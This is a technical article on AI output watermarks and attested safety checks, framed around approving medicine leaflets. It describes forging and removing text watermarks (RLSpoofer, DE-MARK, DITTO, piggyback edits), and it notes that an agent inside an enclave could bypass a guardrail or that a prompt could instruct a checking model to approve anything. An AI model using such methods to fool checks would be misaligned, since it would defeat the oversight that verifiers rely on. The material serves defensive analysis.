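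The 62% success rate against PF depends heavily on the set-up. It fell to 25.3% when Huang and colleagues doubled the training set to 200 pairs, and was 20.8% with 50 pairs. They suggest that PF's pattern becomes harder to capture with more data. Two smaller attackers reached only 29% and 33% with 100 pairs. A provider should not treat 62% as typical, but it also cannot assume that a distortion-free mark is safe.

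The same 4-billion-parameter attacker succeeded between 52% and 58% of the time against the four green-list schemes in the study, and more data helped slightly in the two schemes where this was tested. On the original green list, the older attack succeeded 57% of the time and RLSpoofer 58%, but RLSpoofer needed one hundredth of the examples. The attacker had its lowest success rate, 36%, against PMark, another distortion-free scheme.

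The rewording lowered the quality of the text somewhat. On the PF texts, a GPT model rated RLSpoofer's writing 6.6 and the older attack's 7.7, though the older attack had hardly reproduced the mark. The average similarity to the original was 0.77.

The attack mostly leaves numbers unchanged. Its training gives little reward for changing them, because they matter to the meaning, and more for changing adjectives, verbs and adverbs. This would suit a dishonest supplier, because the wrong dose would probably stay in the leaflet while changes to the words around it added the mark.

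An attacker trained on texts from SWEET, one of the green-list schemes, forged PF's mark 47% of the time without having seen any text marked with PF. An attacker trained on PF texts forged SWEET's mark 0.25% of the time. The 47% rate is hard to explain, because SWEET texts should contain no information about PF's key unless the schemes shared one. Some of the successes may come from wording that PF's detector accepts too easily, whatever the key.

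Providers could change keys often to limit how much an attacker can collect under each one. This would hinder an attack that needs 10,000 outputs, but a supplier could gather 100 pairs quickly. The hospital would also have to test old leaflets against every past key, which would increase its false positives.

### DE-MARK

Forgeries made with the DE-MARK attack had the highest acceptance rates in the MarkSec tests. The attacker sends the provider's model many short prompts, using about 20,000 token queries, to find out which tokens the key makes more likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on four versions of the green-list scheme, with 100 forged texts for each. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries and none of the ordinary texts.

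Many of these forgeries were poor. Li, Zhang and colleagues used an automatic judge to compare each one with genuine marked text, and only 47% to 64% both passed the detector and met the judge's quality standard. But a supplier can write several versions and discard the bad ones. If each attempt independently has a 47% chance of success, five attempts have about a 96% chance of producing at least one usable forgery.

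One version of DE-MARK uses the probabilities that some providers return along with the text. Hiding these probabilities is a weak defence, because in the comparison by An, Park and colleagues, the detector accepted 89% to 96% of forgeries made with them and 82% to 96% of those made without them.

The table summarises the learned attacks. The rates are not directly comparable, because the models, thresholds and definitions of success differ.

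| Attack | What the attacker had | Scheme | Forgeries accepted | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count table, rerun in the DITTO study | Samples of marked and unmarked text | Green list | 10–42% | Perplexity 2.8–6.9 |
| DE-MARK, in the MarkSec study | About 20,000 token queries | Green list, four versions | 98–100% | 47–64% accepted and good enough for the judge |
| DITTO | About 10,000 outputs | Green list | 70–99% | Perplexity 2.4–4.2 |
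| DITTO | About 10,000 outputs | SynthID-Text | 6–89% | Perplexity 2.8–3.9 |
| RLSpoofer, 4-billion-parameter attacker | 100 pairs of texts | PF | 83%, or 62% if the meaning had to survive | Average similarity 0.77 |

### Traces of a learned forgery

A provider may be able to tell some learned forgeries from genuine marks. A green-list key favours certain words after every phrase. A forger who learned from examples knows which words the key favours after a common phrase such as "ask your", but has to guess after a phrase the examples didn't contain. DITTO also gives more weight to common phrases. Its forgeries might therefore carry a strong signal after common phrases and little after rare ones, and the provider could test for that imbalance.

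Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues proposed statistical tests for forged marks in 2024, before DITTO and RLSpoofer appeared. These tests would have practical limits for a hospital. The provider would have to run them, since identifying the marked words requires the key. A 400-token leaflet also gives little evidence once the detector splits the words into groups. And a forger who knew about the test could collect more examples of rare phrases to try to evade it.

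### Why examples do not help to forge a signature

A learner cannot work out how to forge a digital signature by studying examples. Suppose the supplier has 10,000 approved leaflets, each with the gate's signature of its hash. If the supplier changes one digit of a dose, the hash changes completely, and none of the 10,000 signatures helps it produce the new one it needs. Cryptographers design signature schemes so that an attacker who chooses many messages and sees a valid signature on each still cannot sign a new one.

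This also holds when the signature is hidden in the wording. In the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues, the hash functions are public, so the supplier can write a leaflet that carries any hidden bits it likes, but it has no valid signature to hide.

To get a valid mark on a harmful text, the supplier would have to break the signature scheme or find a harmful text with the same SHA-256 hash as an approved one, which could take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. It would have a better chance of stealing the key or getting the gate to sign the wrong file, as Horshack did with his Nikon camera.

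Some schemes with a cryptographic component do not protect against forgery. PF, which Huang and colleagues describe as cryptographic, contains no signature. Its key influences individual word choices, and the detector accepts any text with enough of the favoured words. A signature also protects only the text the provider signed, which in the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues is just the opening block.

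### Changing a text that already has a mark

Piggyback spoofing, which Pang and colleagues described in 2024, is much easier than learning a mark, since the supplier needs only one approved leaflet and a text editor. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker as either changing a few words to alter the overall meaning or inserting harmful material such as hate speech.

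A calculation shows why the mark survives. Take the earlier 200-token leaflet with 140 green tokens and a *z* of about 5.7. Replacing one token can turn at most two red, so *z* falls to 5.4 at worst. Suppose the supplier instead inserts a 20-token sentence, of which ten tokens are green by chance. The leaflet now has 150 green tokens out of 220, and

*z* = (150 − 110) / √55 ≈ 5.4

Both leaflets still score well above a threshold of 4. Changing one word can reverse a dosing instruction, as the earlier change from "not" to "now" did.

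An, Liu and colleagues tested edits to marked text, using 200 news articles and 200 long answers to questions. They used two open models to add marks by rewriting each text, much as a release gate might mark a leaflet after checking it. They then had another model reverse the sentiment of each marked text or insert hate speech.

AUC measures detection as the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen marked text a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%. For green-list marks, the AUC was 94% to 99% after edits that changed the sentiment and 99% to 100% after edits that inserted hate speech. After an honest paraphrase, it was only 67% to 78%. The mark was therefore more likely to survive a small malicious edit than a thorough rewording that kept the meaning.

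### Marks that depend on meaning

An, Liu and colleagues tried to reverse this pattern by using a small neural network to choose the green list based on the meaning of the whole text. Ideally, a paraphrase has the same meaning and so gets nearly the same list, which keeps the mark detectable. An edit that changes the meaning leads to a different list, so the words that were green no longer count.

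They trained the network by trial and error, with a reward for each result they wanted. Let *D*(*x*) be the average probability that the network assigns to the words of text *x* being green. The reward is

*R* = *D*(marked) + *D*(paraphrased) − *D*(sentiment reversed) − *D*(hate speech added) − Σ|*D*(*u*) − 0.5|

The first four terms concern marked text and edited versions of it. The sum, in which *u* stands for the unmarked original and the same three edits of it, keeps the score of unmarked text near 0.5. When An, Liu and colleagues left the edited unmarked texts out of the sum, the network learned to recognise hate speech and give it a low score, whether or not the text had ever carried a mark.

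The table compares the finished method's AUC with the green list's for both models and both sets of texts. A lower figure is better in the last two rows.

| Text given to the detector | Green list | Mark that depends on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, not edited | 99–100% | 95–98% |
| Paraphrased | 67–78% | 95–100% |
| Sentiment reversed | 94–99% | 25–37% |
| Hate speech inserted | 99–100% | 1–5% |

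These are large improvements, for a small loss in detection of unedited text. But in three of the four combinations of model and texts, the detector separated marked text from unmarked text better after the marked text was paraphrased. Paraphrasing cannot strengthen a genuine mark, so the detector may still be partly detecting signs of paraphrasing. AUC also does not show how many altered texts would pass at the strict threshold a certificate needs.

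The more serious problem for a hospital is that the network learned from only two kinds of harmful edit, reversed sentiment and hate speech, and changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg is neither. A provider could train a network on altered doses, but it would have to anticipate every other kind of dangerous edit. An, Liu and colleagues did not test learned forgery, and they note that each new language model needs its own trained network.

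### DualGuard

*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mark meant to both survive and reveal a harmful insertion. A network uses the text so far to produce two sets of word preferences, one standard and one adversarial. Training makes the two sets similar after harmless text and very different after harmful text.

At regular intervals as the model writes, the program measures the difference between the standard and adversarial preferences as 1 − cos(standard, adversarial), which is 0 when the two sets agree completely and 2 when they are opposites. If the result is below a threshold, the program marks the next stretch of text with the standard preferences, and otherwise it uses the adversarial ones. The researchers got balanced results with a threshold of about 1.7.

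The detector averages the same measurement over a finished text, and a high average suggests harmful content. It can then estimate whether the provider's model wrote that content or somebody inserted it later. If the model wrote it, the program would have marked the passage with the adversarial preferences, so the words should fit those preferences more closely than inserted text would.

Li, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert harmful material into marked news articles and book passages generated by two open models. The average AUC for detecting the insertions was 93%, compared with about 50% for ordinary marks, which are not designed to reveal edits. The average AUC for estimating who wrote the harmful material was 87%.

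The results look weaker at a fixed false alarm rate. When the detector wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered texts, it caught 26% to 78% of the insertions, depending on the model and the kind of text. In the worst case, a hospital would reject one good leaflet in 20 and still accept about three-quarters of the altered ones. At the same false alarm rate, the detector correctly attributed 38% to 52% of harmful passages to an outside attacker.

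The test also probably left out the edits that matter most for leaflets, such as a polite sentence with the wrong dose. To make sure the attacks were effective, Li, Ren and colleagues kept only altered texts that a classifier judged malicious. DualGuard's second function, finding out who wrote the harmful passage, mainly helps a provider defend its reputation, since the hospital should reject a dangerous leaflet whoever wrote it.

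### Comparing the leaflet with the approved text

Both of these defences use only the altered text to assess whether an edit was harmful. A verifier who has the original wording can compare the two versions. With a recoverable signature, the pharmacist's software could do this without a copy from the provider, and could show that 5 mg had become 50 mg without any information about warfarin.

The comparison has to cover the whole leaflet. Suppose the supplier inserts "You can take ibuprofen for pain" between two approved sentences. The design by Lin and colleagues tolerates only substitutions within a block, so the software could not recover this block, because the insertion would shift the rest of its text. The software should then show the block as unapproved. If it displayed only the passages it recovered, the pharmacist might see the correct original text and miss the added advice.

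Nobody has built that design, so a hospital that wanted to compare texts today would need a signed copy of the original or an entry in a register of approved leaflets. Software could then find every change, but a pharmacist would still have to judge them. If a supplier corrected the ward's telephone number and changed the daily dose, both edits would appear as a few altered digits.

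## Removing the mark and what its absence proves

Removing a watermark matters much less when the mark stands for approval, because a supplier with an approved leaflet wants to keep it. Most research on removal concerns people who want to get rid of the mark, such as a student who hands in an essay written by a model.

### Two rules for reading a mark

A reader following a labelling rule treats marked content as AI-made, while a reader following an approval rule accepts only marked content as checked. The table applies both rules to leaflets that a model drafted.

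| Leaflet | Labelling rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, passed the check | Correctly labelled as AI-made | Correctly accepted |
| Marked, did not pass | Correctly labelled as AI-made | Wrongly accepted |
| Unmarked, passed the check | AI origin missed | Good leaflet rejected |
| Unmarked, did not pass | AI origin missed | Correctly rejected |

Anyone who can remove marks at will can defeat the labelling rule. Under the approval rule, removing the mark only gets a leaflet rejected and cannot get an unchecked one approved.

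The hospital wrongly approves a leaflet only when it carries a mark but did not pass the check. This can result from a forged mark, a harmful edit, a leaked draft or a chance match. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 leaflets, of which 900 passed the check and 100 did not. The detector finds 66% of the genuine marks, which was textGrain's rate after OpenAI replaced 10% of the words, and has a false positive rate of 1%. The hospital then accepts 594 leaflets that passed and about one that did not.

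If half as many marks survived editing, the hospital would accept 297 good leaflets and still about one unchecked leaflet. But if suppliers could forge marks on half of the failed leaflets, about 50 of the 645 accepted leaflets, or 8%, would be unchecked. Preventing forgery therefore matters more for a certificate than preventing removal.

Removal can still do some harm. A distributor could reword a competitor's leaflet so that it fails the test, and patients might go without the leaflet until the supplier resends the original.

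### Why a determined attacker can remove a mark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that no provider can fully prevent watermark removal. In the paper, a watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the content significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only a stated set of changes, such as replacing up to a fixed share of the words. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

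Their attacker does not need to keep the original text. A student only needs another essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes a different argument. If Q(*x*, *y*) is the quality of an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attack succeeds when it turns *y* into an answer *y*′ with

Detect(*x*, *y*′) = 0 and Q(*x*, *y*′) ≥ Q(*x*, *y*).

The proof makes these assumptions about the attacker:

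1. The attacker can judge the quality of any answer, for example by asking a language model to grade it.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A series of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other in a feasible number of steps.

Suppose the attacker keeps changing the text and undoes every change that lowers its quality. The text then moves at random among the good answers, and after enough changes it no longer depends on the marked text it started from. Since the attacker made the changes without using the key, the final text is also unrelated to the key. A detector will therefore report it as marked only at the false positive rate.

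If the false positive rate is ε, the attack can succeed with a probability close to 1 − ε. The simpler version of the theorem guarantees only about half of this, or about 45% when ε is 10%, because it applies the second assumption only to answers of at least median quality. The attacker does not need the key, the detector or any knowledge of the scheme.

The second assumption fails for a prompt with only one good answer, but such a prompt also leaves no room for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues expect removal to get easier as models improve, because better models can judge and edit text more accurately. In the blog post *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) add that an attacker could use a watermarked model as the judge, since a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry a mark.

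Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news passages from Llama 2 7B, using three watermarking schemes. The average green-list score fell from a *z* of 6.2 to 1.6, just below the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 compared hundreds of successfully attacked texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages for the three schemes were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals. The detection scores are averages, so we can't tell from them how many individual texts lost their marks.

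The theorem does not rule out an unforgeable mark for approved leaflets. The schemes by Lin and colleagues are weak watermarks in this sense, because their marks are guaranteed to survive only the edits that a closeness rule allows. Their definition of unforgeability requires a thoroughly reworded leaflet to lose its mark, since text far from every released output must not verify. The attack also would not help a supplier pass off a rejected leaflet as approved, because the text it produces would verify only by chance.

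### Testing the assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) dispute both assumptions. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write 270 watermarked texts under three schemes, including the green list, and attacked them with seven kinds of edits, from replacing single words to paraphrasing whole documents. Some attacks ran for 1,000 steps.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether the edited texts still depended on their starting points by showing a language model an edited text and two possible originals. The model picked the right original in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models got the rest right. The researchers conclude that hundreds of edits are too few for the attack to work as the theorem describes. But many of the texts in the study did lose their marks. A text may be recognisable from its topics and structure long after its mark has gone, so matching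 it to its original does not show that the mark survived.

Automatic judges were also unreliable. On 795 human-rated edits, the best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77%. An attacker who relies on such a judge will accept some harmful changes and reject some good ones, and the errors accumulate over a long series of edits.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can connect every good answer to every other. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one edit at a time would probably produce an incoherent mixture partway through. In a medicine leaflet, "Take two 1 mg tablets" and "Take one 2 mg tablet" give the same dose, but changing one into the other word by word gives a wrong dose in between. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that larger edits could avoid this problem.

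On average, the attacks removed 26% of the marks. The success rate fell to about 10% after volunteers judged whether the edited texts were as good as the originals. But these averages include methods that rarely worked, and a real attacker would choose a better one. After the human review, the best method succeeded 23% of the time against the green list and 49% against SIR, a scheme that chooses its favoured words by meaning. These figures are rough because the volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination of scheme and method.

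If both assumptions hold, the theorem describes what happens after enough edits. The experiments show only how far particular tools got in a limited number of steps, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make the attack practical. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence that marks will resist newer models.

An attacker may also have an easier method, which is to have a language model rewrite the whole text. In the MarkSec tests, Li and colleagues compared several ways of removing text marks. Once they also required acceptable quality, rewriting did better than the method that removed the most marks. For green-list marks, it also often did better than methods that first tried to learn which words the key favoured. Removal therefore requires only a marked text and another model, whereas a learned forgery requires examples of the provider's marked output.

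SynthID-Text, the mark in Gemini's text, may also have a weakness. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang analyse a version of its detector that averages the scores from every round of the tournament. They prove that this average is vulnerable when the number of rounds increases, and claim that an attacker without inside access can use this to break the scheme completely.

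### Image editors that discard a mark

AI image editors can remove a mark even when the user only wants a cleaner picture. In *One Prompt Is Enough*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) marked photographs with three published schemes and asked six editing models from OpenAI and Google to reproduce the photographs. They made one request per photograph, without access to the key or detector, and collected 100 results for each scheme and editor pair, or 1,800 in all.

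The table shows results for the oldest and newest editor from each company. The bit error rate is the share of hidden bits that the detector reads wrongly, and guessing would give 50%. Similarity compares the edited picture with the marked one, and 1 means they are identical.

| Editor | DwtDct | DwtDctSvd | RivaGAN | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 49% | 49% | 46% | 0.41 |
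| GPT Image 2 | 43% | 45% | 36% | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana | 41% | 42% | 16% | 0.57 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 41% | 27% | 12% | 0.88 |

OpenAI's editors did more damage to the marks but also changed the pictures more. Google's Nano Banana 2 reproduced the pictures much more faithfully and still left the DwtDct mark almost unreadable. In further tests of DwtDct with two of the editors, the damage hardly depended on whether the request mentioned hidden information. A user who asks an editor to restore a photograph could therefore remove the mark by accident.

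Yang and colleagues did not test SynthID. They also set no threshold for a successful removal, so their results do not give a success rate. The bit error rates would still matter for a hidden digital signature, because even 12% of bits read wrongly would make it invalid unless the mark included enough redundancy to correct them.

For a release check, the mark should be lost here, because the editor redraws every pixel and the result is not the picture that the gate checked. A redrawn medicine label could have a different digit in the dose. The new file may also carry a provenance record from the editor's provider, which the hospital should not mistake for approval.

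### The SynthID claim of April 2026

In April 2026 a developer with the username Aloshdenny claimed to have decoded the SynthID mark in Google's images. The developer had analysed about 200 plain test images from Gemini, without any special access. According to Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*, Aloshdenny admitted that the method did not erase the mark. At best, it kept the detector from finding the mark.

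Google rejected the claim. A spokesperson told The Verge, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID ..." as quoted in AI Directory's *developer claims google synthid watermark can be copied or weakened*. Neither report gives a success rate for the method.

It makes no practical difference to a verifier whether the mark is gone or only unreadable, because either way the verifier has no valid mark. The developer, Aloshdenny, also said that the method could insert the mark into other images. If true, this would be more serious for an approval rule, because it would allow forgery. In the statement quoted, Google denies only systematic removal.

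A SynthID watermark can survive ordinary handling. In July 2026 one helped expose a hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell that people had screenshotted and shared on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This is a single case, and SynthID could not have helped expose a fake that had lost its watermark.

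### What light editing costs honest suppliers

Robustness still matters under an approval rule because honest users may edit approved text, for example to simplify a sentence or update a telephone number. textGrain detects its mark in only 66% of lightly edited leaflets, so 34 of every 100 approved leaflets lose their approval after light editing, compared with 8 of every 100 unedited ones.

Delbianco and colleagues simulated a simple tournament watermark in which each score depends on a token and the four before it. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random, the chance that all five are unchanged is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The detector cannot identify which positions are intact, so the damaged ones weaken the signal. A text would have to be nearly three times as long to make up for the loss.

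In the simulation, with a tenth of each text's tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the mark in 24% of 200-token texts and 90% of 3,200-token texts. These figures apply to one artificial watermark and random replacements. Real edits tend to cluster in a few sentences, which would leave more of the five-token stretches intact.

If a third of good leaflets failed the test, staff might ignore the results, and unchecked leaflets could then get through without anyone forging a mark. The supplier could prevent many of these failures by making its edits before the release check.

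### What a missing mark can mean

A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a valid one. In the earlier example with 1,000 leaflets, 405 have no detectable mark. Of these, 306 passed the check and lost their marks, and 99 never passed. About three-quarters of the leaflets the hospital rejects had therefore passed. If nobody forges marks, finding a mark multiplies by 66 the odds that a leaflet passed, while finding none divides them by only about three.

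An unmarked leaflet may never have had a mark. A pharmacist may have written it, or the supplier may have used a model from another company or an open model that adds no watermark. The leaflet may also be older than the marking system. OpenAI, for example, began adding SynthID to its images only in May 2026, so earlier ones would not have it. If the provider marks only approved text, the leaflet may have failed the release check or never gone through it.

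The leaflet may also have had a mark that the detector can no longer find because somebody edited the text or deliberately reworded it. Or the text may be too short to give enough evidence. The European code of practice requires signatories to watermark free-form text only above 200 tokens, so a short dosing label might carry no mark.

With images, a missing visible label means even less. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that since August 2026 Google has let users remove the visible watermark from AI content, leaving only the invisible SynthID mark, which only a detector can find.

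Detectors can also give overconfident results. Delbianco and colleagues simulated an editor replacing 15% of the tokens in marked texts. A detector calibrated on unedited text then wrongly ruled out the mark in 80% to 99.8% of them, compared with about 10% when it was calibrated for edited text. The researchers recommend that detectors have the option to return "inconclusive" as well as a positive or negative result. An inconclusive result would give the hospital a reason to ask for the original, but not to accept the leaflet.

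Failure to detect a mark does not establish that a person wrote the text. This leaves a gap in the hospital's policy, which requires the release mark only on AI-drafted leaflets. A supplier whose AI-drafted leaflet failed the check could remove any mark that shows its origin and claim that a person wrote it. The pharmacist could not disprove this claim from the missing mark, so the leaflet could avoid the approval rule and reach patients. To close the gap, the hospital would have to require every leaflet, whoever wrote it, to carry the release mark or pass an equally strict review by hospital staff.

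## Proving that the check ran, and what a pass is worth

A hospital that requires a release mark on every leaflet still has to trust that the provider ran the check, because a valid mark shows only that somebody used the key. Two techniques could give the hospital evidence that the check ran. In hardware attestation, secure hardware signs a statement of which program ran and what it produced. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider proves mathematically that a stated calculation gave a stated result, without revealing the secret inputs.

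### How hardware attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. Phones use one to guard cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". A program in such an environment runs in an isolated space called an enclave.

Jin and colleagues explain how a program in an enclave can prove what it did. For a gate that releases leaflets, the steps would be:

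1. The provider publishes the code of the gate program *f*, including the release check.
2. The hardware loads *f* into an enclave and computes a hash of it, the measurement *m*. Changing one line of *f* gives a different *m*.
3. The program runs in isolation. It takes the supplier's request *x* and any secret input, such as the provider's own instructions to the model, and produces a leaflet *r* that has passed the check.
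4. The program computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*), a hash of the request and the leaflet together.
5. The hardware signs *m* and *d* with a key that the provider cannot read. The signed document is the attestation.
6. The pharmacist's software verifies the signature with certificates from the hardware or cloud company. It then computes *m* from the published code and *d* from the request and the leaflet, and compares both with the signed values.

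If everything matches, that exact program released that exact leaflet. Somebody still has to read the code, because a program that ran the check and released the leaflet regardless of the result could get an equally valid attestation.

The hospital also has to trust the chip vendor. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves the trust to the vendor's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side channels (information leaks through signals such as timing). This is still better for the hospital, because the vendor has less reason than the provider to hide a skipped dosing check.

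### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues' system, Proof-of-Guardrail, runs an AI agent and its safety check together in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's platform measures the wrapper program, which contains the public check. The developer's private agent enters afterwards as a secret input, so users can verify the check without seeing the developer's prompts.

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the check's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times, and the agent's answer 100 times. Verification correctly failed in all 210 cases. The tests show that the software compares the right values, but they did not include an attack on the enclave.

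Running inside the enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower, because of the encryption and the extra network connections.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answering the ToxicChat prompts | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answering factual questions | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

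Jin and colleagues give an average of 34%, which fits the two ToxicChat rows, but the average of all four rows is about 30%. Producing an attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and a user could verify it in about 5 milliseconds.

The enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server at $0.0104, mainly because the whole system has to fit in memory. A month of continuous use would cost about $140 instead of $8, which is still a small sum for a company that sells medical leaflets.

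The proof has several gaps. Llama Guard and the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave, and the program reached them over the internet. The attested code shows which service it called and can confirm that it reached the genuine one, but it can't show which model the service ran. The attestation therefore proves only that the program requested a verdict from an outside service and acted on the answer.

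In the public demonstration, a Telegram bot, the attestation covered the answer but not the question, so someone could present an attested "Yes, that is safe" as the reply to a different question. A complete leaflet is less exposed to this misuse because it makes sense without the request.

The agent is another weak point, because the hardware does not measure it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the check. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's secret input to prompts, which the computer cannot execute as a program.

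The design also relies on Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. That is reasonable when a small developer rents Amazon's servers. But some AI providers run their own clouds, and a provider that attested its own gate on its own platform would be vouching for itself.

Since Llama Guard is open, the pharmacist could also run it on the leaflet herself in less than a second, without any attestation. Attestation is more useful when the check covers something she does not have, such as the web pages a fact checker consulted or the steps an agent took before it answered. It is less useful for human review, because an enclave can show that the program received an approval signed with a reviewer's key, but not that the reviewer read the leaflet.

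### KNOX and attestable audits

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system for regulators who want to observe an AI agent before it goes on sale. The system attests a record of everything the agent tried to do, including the actions it blocked, whereas Proof-of-Guardrail attests that one answer went through one fixed check.

For each request, a planning model lists the actions that the task should need, such as reading a file and then sending an email. A monitor compares every action with the list and blocks any that differ. It then adds the action and its verdict to a chain of hashes,

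*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ)

where *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i* and ‖ means joining the pieces together. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so deleting or reordering an entry changes the last value. One attestation of that last value, together with a hash of the record's structure, therefore covers the whole record. A provider of leaflets could use such a chain to show a regulator how many drafts its gate had rejected.

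KNOX also runs its models inside secure hardware, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, and records a hash of each model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). This closes the gap that outside services leave in Proof-of-Guardrail, but only for models the operator can run itself.

In tests with three open models as agents, the monitor blocked every unauthorised tool call and allowed every permitted one. It makes these decisions by checking for exact hash matches, so a perfect score is unsurprising. Applying privacy law takes judgement, so KNOX uses another language model as the judge. The privacy tests used a pool of 75 lawful and 75 unlawful disclosures. For the three agents, the judge blocked 100%, 82% and 100% of the unlawful disclosures they attempted, and allowed 96%, 93% and 90% of the lawful ones. The attestation is equally valid whether the judge's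 verdict is right or wrong.

KNOX's extra work took less than 1% of the running time. Duddu and colleagues measured only what KNOX adds to a system that already runs in secure hardware, so this figure is not comparable with the 25% to 38% for Proof-of-Guardrail. They cite other tests in which the overhead of the hardware itself was below 7%.

Attestable audits, which Schnabl and others proposed in 2025, apply the same technology at an earlier stage. An auditor tests a model in secure hardware, and users get proof that they are talking to the model that passed. One audit covers everything the model writes, so there is no extra check to run on each answer. But a model that gets 99% of doses right in an audit may still get the dose wrong in the warfarin leaflet. Jin and colleagues add that a developer can adopt a new guardrail without repeating a full audit.

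### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof does not require trust in a chip maker. Suppose the release check is a classifier *C* with weights *W*. The provider wants to prove that *C*(*W*, *r*) = pass for the leaflet *r*, while keeping *W* secret. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to *W*, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
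2. It runs the classifier on the leaflet and records every intermediate number.
3. It commits to this record in the same way, so it cannot change the numbers later.
4. A hash of the commitments determines random challenges. The provider answers them with values that fit together only if every step of the calculation was correct.
5. The pharmacist's software checks the answers against the leaflet, the verdict and the published fingerprint.

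The proof can be much shorter than the calculation because two different polynomials of degree *D* in one variable agree at no more than *D* points. If the provider expresses its calculation as polynomials, a false claim will almost certainly fail at a random point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system in which most challenges come from a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers, and a false proof passes with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³.

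Proofs like this were impractical for large models until recently, and they still take a lot of computation. The table compares three systems. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

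| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 s of chip time for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 processor threads | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s on one processor core | No |

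FlashProve comes from Anthropic and several partners. The model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. FlashProve processes requests in batches of 24, so a single leaflet would probably wait nearly four minutes for its batch. Per chip, FlashProve took 72 to 94 times as long as ordinary software took to run the model. Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as his own version of the model takes to run, and that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for 10,000 leaflets would cost $640. A hospital supplier could afford this, but the provider of a free chatbot probably could not.

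Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model, so he recommends the system for open ones. A hospital could run an open classifier itself, but it can verify a proof on an ordinary processor, without the expensive hardware that a 32-billion-parameter model needs.

The proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary calculations with rounded decimals can vary slightly from one run to the next. For Qwen2.5, Sable's whole-number version predicted the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies from Llama 4 Maverick matched the top choice of FlashProve's version at every token. Song sees this mismatch as a fundamental weakness, since customers get the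 ordinary version. The mismatch matters less for a release check, because the provider can let any model write the leaflet and use the whole-number classifier as the check itself, provided that somebody measures how often the classifier is wrong.

A classifier's verdict can be a single word such as "safe", so a classifier also suits FlashProve's default setting, which proves a single token. A written review would be riskier because, according to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter reply. A supplier could cut "This leaflet is safe except for the dose" to "This leaflet is safe" and still have a valid proof.

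FlashProve's designers have suggested using it to prove that a check ran. In an example from UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, a developer proves that an advanced security model examined its software for vulnerabilities. The hospital would need to see the whole prompt in such a case, because a supplier could instruct the model to approve whatever followed. UA.News reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also warns that the working code, the published protocol and the version with machine-checked proofs may not match exactly.

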